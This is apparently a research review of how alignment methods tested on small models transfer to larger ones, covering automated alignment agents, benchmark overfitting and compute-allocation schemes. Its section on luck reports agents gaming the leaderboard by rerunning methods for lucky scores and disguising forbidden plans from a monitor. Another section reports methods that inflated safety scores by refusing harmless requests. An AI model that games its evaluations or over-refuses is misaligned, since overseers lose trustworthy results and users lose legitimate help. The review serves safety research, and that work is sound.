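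A second version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The abstract adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserve general capability, and now describes the human researchers' competing methods as "one-shot". The main results are the same.

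A method failed the capability check only if a model's whole confidence interval on a test fell below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of 11 points or more. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and they fell by 9.5 to 12 points with the methods for five of the targeted failures. The method for reward hacking also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. A developer might well reject a method that reduced capabilities this much, even if it passed the check.

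### Retraining with the winners on larger models

Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure, picked the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and trained a larger model with it.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed in the search | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
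| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2 |

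The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted on the larger model for all ten failures. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, for example Phi instead of Llama, so these methods did not depend on quirks of one developer's models.

Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to help choose the methods, so its scores slightly overstate how well the methods work. Two other results don't have this problem. The method at the top of each leaderboard, before any selection on the held-out benchmark, also beat the untrained small model on that benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, which they had not used to choose the methods. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke a particular failure over several turns of conversation, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. In these tests, both the small and the larger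 models showed less of the targeted behaviour after training in almost every comparison.

The study by Chen and colleagues is the best direct evidence so far that alignment methods found on small models can help larger ones. But the largest increase in model size was less than fivefold, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. The paper shows the gains on the larger models as bars without numbers, so readers can see the direction of the effects but can only estimate their sizes. Chen and colleagues also tested only one method per failure on the larger models, so the study can't show whether the small models ranked the methods correctly or whether a lower-ranked method would have worked better on the larger models.

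### How much of the score is luck?

Chen and colleagues compared the AARs with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down each idea but could not test and revise it. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that the AAR's figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

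A rough calculation shows how much picking the top-scoring method can inflate its result. Suppose 150 equally good methods are tested on four benchmarks of 200 questions each, and the original model answers half the questions correctly. The standard error on each benchmark is about 3.5 percentage points, or 7% of the gap to a perfect score, and averaging over the four benchmarks reduces it to 3.5% of the gap. The best of the 150 methods would appear to close about 9 percentage points more of the gap than it really does. That matters little for a method that closes 82% of the gap, but it could account for a third of the 26% closed for sycophancy.

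Chen and colleagues used another model to monitor 1,601 attempts by agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Anthropic expects the monitoring model caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but cautions that this may not be true of future models.

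Chen and colleagues also tested whether a higher leaderboard rank meant better behaviour in Petri's conversations. For two failures, they audited four methods from different parts of the ranking 100 times each. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
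| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the winner was no better than a middling method, and the method near the bottom was worse than no training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the models have learned all they can from the benchmarks or that small models can't become much safer. Eight methods are too few to decide between these explanations. If the pattern is general, a small-scale search can separate useful methods from poor ones but can't pick the best, so a team would do better to try several of the leading methods on a larger model than to rely on the top-ranked one.

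### Why one benchmark is too few

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents need several benchmarks by having a team of agents optimize a single one. It measured prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the method made the model worse.

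Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained 453 models in total, with each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not seen, the average change was close to zero for every team.

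Refusing more often was an easy way to raise some of these scores. A separate check rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

In both experiments, the methods that won on a single benchmark failed before anyone changed the model's size. They had never reduced the targeted failure in general, even on the small model. A team that tried one of them on a large model and saw no benefit could easily have concluded instead that small-scale results don't transfer. Testing the small model on new benchmarks would reveal the problem with much less compute than a large training run.

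### Searches that began on large models

Chen and colleagues also ran searches directly on larger models. These searches show that agents can search at scale, but they are not evidence of transfer, because no method had to move from a small model to a large one.

Twelve agents worked for seven days on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve did the same on Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent had eight processors. If all the processors were busy throughout, each search used about 16,000 processor-hours, about 200 times the training time for 150 methods in the small searches. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by Petri. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B.

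Some methods produced larger improvements than the accepted ones but were rejected for their side effects. On the 32-billion-parameter model, one such method scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted method, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. That problem accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that search. On the 72-billion-parameter model, almost half of all submissions scored below the threshold for some side effect or failed to produce a usable gain, and the highest-scoring rejected methods all made the model refuse too much.

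In the search closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after the full alignment training, closed 72%.

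The comparison probably makes the search look better than it is, because Sonnet 5 optimized the same score that the 65% comes from, and that figure is the best of many attempts. The full training also has to address many problems beyond the ten that Petri measured here. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

This result is also a reason not to rely too much on small-scale findings about which kinds of method work. In a sycophancy experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, agents that could change only the data for ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, while unrestricted agents closed 26%. Sonnet 5 could also change only the data, but it did far better. The two searches differed in their failures, scores and training methods, so the contrast doesn't establish a scale trend. Still, a team that had given up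 on changing only the data after the small experiment might have missed a useful approach on the larger model.

### Training on documents about AI behaviour

The third case concerns an earlier stage of training. Language models learn from internet text that includes many discussions and stories about AI systems turning against people. Models might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave and then behave that way, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Developers could try to counter it by adding documents in which AI systems behave well to the training data.

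Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training models on synthetic documents about AI behavior. According to OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, these models chose the aligned option in about 75% of test questions after training on documents about well-behaved AI, and in about 60% after training on documents about misbehaving AI. The questions described fictional situations in which an AI could deceive someone, seek power or otherwise misbehave.

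OpenAI tested whether the effect would hold in a model closer to the frontier. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misaligned AI, while the third got neither set. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and the later training for particular skills. All three versions then received the same reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions. The researchers left out the usual safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

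| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions | aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, with smaller differences than in the original study |
| Seven chat tests, including deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight | little difference between the two kinds of document on five tests; each kind did better on one of the others |
| Tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that invite cheating | no significant difference between the three models on average |

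The effect thus went in the same direction as the original on questions similar to the training documents. It weakened as the tests became less similar, and the difference was smaller even on Tice and colleagues' second set of questions, which came from an AI safety textbook, than on their first.

On the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents did as well as or better than the model without extra documents. But the model trained on misaligned documents did about as well as the one trained on aligned documents, and did better on one test of concern for human well-being. Without this control, the researchers could have concluded that good examples had made the model more aligned. OpenAI speculates that either kind of document may make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. On most chat tests, alignment also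 improved during reinforcement learning, and this change was larger than the effect of the documents.

OpenAI's results don't show that the method stops working as models grow, because the reasoning training and most of the tests were also new. The effect might also have faded in Tice and colleagues' models if those models had been given the chat and agent tests. OpenAI tried only one set of documents at one point in training, and its researchers think that more data, other kinds of document or an earlier start might work better.

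In the pretraining studies, small models ranked the datasets fairly well, which gave some hope for alignment methods that change the training text. But those studies scored the models soon after pretraining, on the same tests at both sizes. A developer who screens documents for alignment needs the effect to last through all later training. It would be more realistic to put a small model through a short version of that training before comparing the documents.

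### Comparing the three attempts

| | Weak-to-strong method | Methods for ten failures | Documents about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Claude Sonnet 4 | open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | similar to o4-mini |
| Increase in size | unknown | 1.8 to 4.7 times | unknown |
| Other changes | data and training system | model family in four of ten cases | later training and most tests |
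| What the method relies on | the strong model's preferences before training | mostly the model's own answers and fixed rules | fictional examples of AI behaviour |
| Outcome | +0.5 points, within the noise | improvement on all ten | clear effect only on questions close to the documents |

These three cases can't show how quickly transfer gets worse as the size gap between models widens. The successful case had the smallest known increase in size, but it also had the fewest other changes, with the same kind of training and the same tests used for the small and larger models. In the other two cases, the developers have not published the sizes of the larger models, and the new data or training could explain the weak results even if size had no effect.

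Some of these methods have requirements that a team can check before a large run. A method that corrects labels with the strong model's preferences needs those preferences to be clear, which a team can measure on a sample of the new data without training anything. This check would have revealed the problem with the EM posterior method at once. Methods that train a model on its own better answers need the model to already produce some good answers, which a team can also check on a sample. Training on documents has no equally simple check, because its effect depends on what the model learns from them and how much of that later training preserves.

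The effects of the methods for the ten failures could also depend on later training. Chen and colleagues tested their models right after about half an hour of training and acknowledge that they don't know whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's experiment is a reason to test this before relying on the methods in a production model.

All three cases also leave open whether alignment methods rank in the same order on small and larger models, because nobody tried the less successful methods on the larger model. Testing them would take little compute when fine-tuning runs are short. For example, researchers could train the 4-billion-parameter model with ten methods from across the sycophancy leaderboard. That model is twice the size of the small one, where a run takes half an hour, so the training would take about ten processor-hours, or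 thirty with three seeds per method. The ten methods form 45 pairs, enough for a first rough estimate of decision accuracy for one alignment failure.

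## Dividing a fixed compute budget among model sizes

A team with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how many methods to test, at which model sizes, and how many to carry forward. Suppose it has 256 units of compute, and a run takes 64 units at the largest size and 1 at the smallest. It could test four methods on the largest model, leaving most of its ideas untested, or 256 methods on the smallest, leaving no compute to check the winner on a larger one. Researchers who tune hyperparameters face a similar problem and have a standard way of handling it.

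### Successive halving

Karnin and colleagues published a procedure called successive halving in 2013, and Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to hyperparameter tuning in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). A team using successive halving divides its compute budget equally among several rounds. In the first round, it trains every option for a short time and drops the worse half. In each later round, it divides the same amount of compute among the remaining options, so each gets twice as much training as in the round before, and again drops the worse half. It stops when one option is left. With 64 options this takes six rounds, and each of the last two options gets 32 times as much training in the final round as in the first.

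The procedure saves compute by dropping bad options early. Suppose that after t training steps every option's loss is within γ(t) of its final value. Once γ(t) is smaller than half the gap between two options' final losses, their current losses rank them correctly. A very bad option has a large gap to the best one, so a short run is enough to rule it out, and only options nearly as good as the best need long runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar work out an example with n options whose final losses are evenly spaced. Halving is certain to find the best one with a budget of about 4n × log₂(n), while dividing the budget equally can require n². For 64 options that is 1,536 against 4,096, and for 1,000 options about 40,000 against a million. In one of their experiments, with 100 settings for a classifier, halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than equal division.

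Nobody knows γ(t) beforehand, so a team can't be sure that an option it dropped would not have recovered. It also has to guess whether to start with many short runs or fewer long ones. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this guess by running several versions in turn. One version starts 81 options with 1 unit of training each, then continues with 27, 9, 3 and finally 1, tripling the training each time. Another starts with 27 options and 3 units each, and the last trains all 5 of its options for the full 81 units. The paper recommends keeping a third or a quarter of the options per round. The version with the most options did best in most of the experiments, but not all.

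Li and colleagues varied the number of training steps, the amount of data and the number of input features, but not model size. The theory assumes that early scores approach the final one. A longer run continues training the same model, but a larger model is a new one, so a method's scores on small models may not approach its score on the target model. Li and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with decision trees. The best depth for a tree grows with the amount of data, so a test on a small sample favours trees that are too shallow for the full dataset. They advise expressing such settings in a form that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

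For the same reason, a team that moves to a larger model should be ready to retune. *Faynt* (2026), which trains models to play the fighting game Melee, ran successive halving separately at 10 million and 75 million parameters, with training length as the resource. At 75 million parameters, the search chose a learning rate half as large as the one the researchers had carried over.

Halving can also drop runs that start slowly but would do well later, because it removes whichever runs are behind at each cut. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) adds a second model that predicts how each learning curve will continue, and keeps the runs with the lowest predicted loss, which helps only if the predictions are good.

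### A tournament across four model sizes

Suppose a team wants to find the best of 64 pretraining methods, and each doubling of model size quadruples the compute needed for a run. If the team keeps the best quarter of the methods each time it doubles the size, every round uses the same amount of compute. The last column gives the compute used by the same procedure for fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, where doubling the size only doubles the compute needed for a run.

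| Model size | Methods tested | Cost of the round, pretraining | Cost of the round, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 × 1 = 64 | 64 × 1 = 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 × 4 = 64 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 × 64 = 64 | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Total | | 256 | 120 |

For pretraining, the tournament uses as much compute as four runs at the largest size. If the best method passes each of the three cuts with probability 0.8, it wins 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. Four methods picked at random and trained at the largest size would include it only 6% of the time.

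The advantage depends on the small runs being informative. If their rankings are no better than chance, the best method has a 1/4 chance of surviving each cut and is selected 1.6% of the time, the same as picking one of the 64 at random. Large runs of four randomly chosen methods would then be the better choice. The two plans are equally good when the best method has about a 40% chance of surviving each cut.

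The tournament trains only one method at the largest size, so it can't show that the winner beats any alternative at that size. Training a baseline at every size takes another 85 units of compute, 64 of them for the largest model. The team could also skip size 4 and train all four survivors from size 2 at the largest size. This raises the total from 256 to 384 units, but the best method has to survive only two cuts, so it is among the finalists 64% of the time. The extra compute may well be worthwhile, because the top method for deception in Chen and colleagues' search did no better in realistic conversations than one from the middle of the leaderboard.

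Small runs save much less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The tournament's 120 units are enough for 15 runs at the largest size, and 15 random methods would include the best one 23% of the time. The tournament is therefore about twice as likely to succeed as random large runs, compared with eight times as likely in pretraining. Training all 64 methods at the largest size would make the cuts unnecessary and use 512 units, about four times as much as the tournament. In pretraining, it would use 4,096 units, 16 times as much as the pretraining tournament.

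Li and colleagues also found that early elimination saves more when training time grows faster than the amount of data. In one experiment, training time grew with the square of the data, and their method was 70 times faster than random search. They calculate that if training time had grown in proportion to the data, the method could have been at most about 50 times faster.

### Dividing runs when the aim is a trend

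Successive halving picks a winner but doesn't predict how well that winner will do on the target model. To make that prediction, a team fits a trend across several model sizes and must decide how many runs to do at each size. Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for this, meant for scaling laws that predict pretraining loss.

Their rule starts with the error at each size. If a team tries M random settings and keeps the best, the gap between its loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to

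M^(−2/γ),

where γ is now the effective number of hyperparameters at that size. With γ = 1, doubling the number of runs cuts the error to a quarter, and with γ = 2 it cuts the error in half. To match the accuracy of 100 runs at γ = 2, a team needs only about 14 runs at γ = 1, but about 858 at γ = 3. Small models tend to have a higher γ, so they need more runs.

Errors at some sizes also affect the prediction more than others. When a team fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, an error at one size shifts the prediction by that error times a weight:

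weight = 1/K + (target − centre) × (size − centre) / S,

where K is the number of sizes, "centre" is their average position on the logarithmic scale, and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. With four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error at the largest size passes into the prediction in full, and an error at the second-smallest has no effect. With a target four steps beyond the largest size, the weights grow to −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9.

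The best division minimizes the sum of the weighted errors for a given budget. The table applies Lourie and colleagues' formula to their example, in which each size takes four times as much compute as the one before. It assumes a budget of 739 units and the same spread of losses at every size.

| Size | Cost of one run | γ | Weight (ignoring sign) | Runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 63 | 63 |
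| Second | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 160 |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 512 |

The smallest size gets most of the runs, but the largest gets 69% of the compute. The second size gets a single run to constrain the fit, which is reasonable only because that size's weight is zero for this target.

Lourie and colleagues leave carrying out the full protocol to future work. The derivation also assumes that two runs with the same settings give the same loss, and that the loss falls towards a known floor, but their earlier results showed that small runs give poor estimates of that floor.

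The weights apply to any straight-line fit, including a line for how a method's benefit changes with model size. For that line, the main error often comes from variation between training seeds, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The best number of runs at each size is then proportional to that size's weight divided by the square root of the compute per run. In the example above, this gives four runs at the smallest size for every run at each of the two largest sizes. Both rules put most of the compute into the largest model the team can train several times.

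### Calibrating the small runs first

All these plans assume that small runs help predict the results of large ones. A team can test this before committing the budget by training a few methods at both sizes and measuring decision accuracy. It can then use the result to decide how many methods to keep after each cut.

Decision accuracy differs from the chance that the best method survives. The best of 64 methods usually stands out somewhat, so it can lose many comparisons and still finish in the top quarter. If the methods' true benefits and the errors of the small runs are both normally distributed, the best method's chances of surviving the first cut are roughly as follows:

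| Decision accuracy | Chance that the best of 64 methods is in the top 16 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% |

At 70%, the first cut in the tournament is about as reliable as the example assumed. At 60%, the team should keep half the methods or more, and near 50% it should spend the money on large runs. In later cuts, the remaining methods are closer in performance and so harder to rank, but the models are also closer to the target size.

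Calibrating on very few methods can mislead. Five methods form ten pairs, and if the small runs carried no information at all, the small and large runs would still agree on the order of at least eight pairs 12% of the time. With ten methods, the chance of agreement on at least 32 of the 45 pairs is about 5%. The team should include methods that did badly on the small model, because otherwise it can't find out whether the small runs reject good methods. It also needs more than one seed at the large size, or noise in the large runs will look like a failure of the small ones.

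Calibration takes little compute for fine-tuning but a lot for pretraining. Training ten methods once at sizes 1 and 8 takes 90 units for fine-tuning and 650 for pretraining, which is more than twice the compute for the whole tournament. A team that pretrains models would have to use the same calibration for several searches or rely on models that others have already trained.

Results from calibrating on a medium-sized model may not hold at the target size, although this approach saves money. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested formulas that use small models to choose how often to repeat a limited dataset. The simplest formula picked the best option at 80 million parameters in all four tests. Two more flexible versions, fitted to models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, picked four repetitions at 520 million for all three datasets.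 The resulting loss was 0.07 nats (the usual unit of loss) above the best option's on one dataset, but 1.15 and 1.44 nats above it on the others, which are very large errors. The researchers developed the formula after they had the data, so these were checks on existing results.

### When to skip small runs

A team should skip small runs if the small model doesn't show the failure or lacks an ability that the method needs. A tournament would eliminate such a method in the first round, so the team has to budget compute for a separate large run to test it.

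Screening is unnecessary when the large trial takes little enough compute. A team with three ideas for fine-tuning a model it can download may as well train all three on that model. Screening also helps less when each run has a large fixed overhead. Li and colleagues tried their method on 117 mostly small datasets, where starting a run took a large part of the total time, so shorter runs saved little. Random search with twice the budget did better there than every more sophisticated method. They also point out that searching many options is most useful when good ones are rare. If a third of the ideas would work, a few large runs will probably find one.

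Evaluation can cost more than training, as Jamieson and Talwalkar note, and halving requires about twice as many evaluations as testing every option once. Small models are cheaper to train, but people need just as long to read their answers. The tournament above trains and evaluates 85 models. Suppose people have to read long conversations with each model, and this costs 64 units per model, as much as a training run at the largest size. The tournament then costs 5,696 units instead of 256. For the same money, the team could train and evaluate 44 randomly chosen methods at the largest size, which would include the best one 69% of the time.

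### When ideas become cheap

Automated search makes it easy to produce candidate methods. Wen and colleagues began their project believing that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents can do much of this work, that shortage matters less, and the hard part may become finding out which methods really work.

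A simple calculation supports this. If a team picks the top-scoring method out of n, its expected true benefit above the average method is

r × s × (expected best of n),

where s is the spread of the true benefits, r is the correlation between the test score and the true benefit, and the last factor is the one in the earlier table on false winners. Going from 150 methods to 1,000 raises that factor from 2.65 to 3.24, or by 22%. Improving the test so that r rises from 0.5 to 0.61 gives the same gain with the original 150. Better tests are therefore often the better investment once a team has a few hundred candidates. The calculation assumes that benefits follow a bell curve, however. If one method in a thousand is far better than all the rest, searching more widely could be worth much more.

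Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to take over running experiments before they can reliably design measures of success. He says designing these measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research and is closer to conceptual work, where there is no clear signal of progress. He sees little need to speed up the automation of running experiments, because the skills required overlap heavily with those needed for AI research in general. He thinks people who want to help should instead give more priority to deciding what the agents ought to measure.

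*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. It sets aside sabotage by agents and failure to find a solution, and argues that the results can still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because important parts of alignment research are vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Unlike a team that knows it has failed to find a solution, a team with an undetected error would go on to deploy a model it wrongly believes to be safe. Asking agents to review the work helps only in part, because people can check a flaw that an agent reports much more easily than a report that nothing is missing.

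The strongest evidence on the other side is that automated search has already worked for failures that people know how to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but notes that benchmarks and auditing tools already quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that a lack of human ideas was no longer limiting progress on these failures. The result doesn't show that measurement was easy, because the agents relied on several benchmarks per failure that other people had already built.

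*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers another reason for optimism. Companies have a strong incentive to solve problems with evaluation, because these problems also slow down the automation of other sciences and of AI research itself. This is most reassuring for alignment work where, as in ordinary science, an experiment can show that an idea is wrong. It is less reassuring for questions that no available experiment can settle, such as whether a measure that works on current models will still measure the same thing in much more capable ones.
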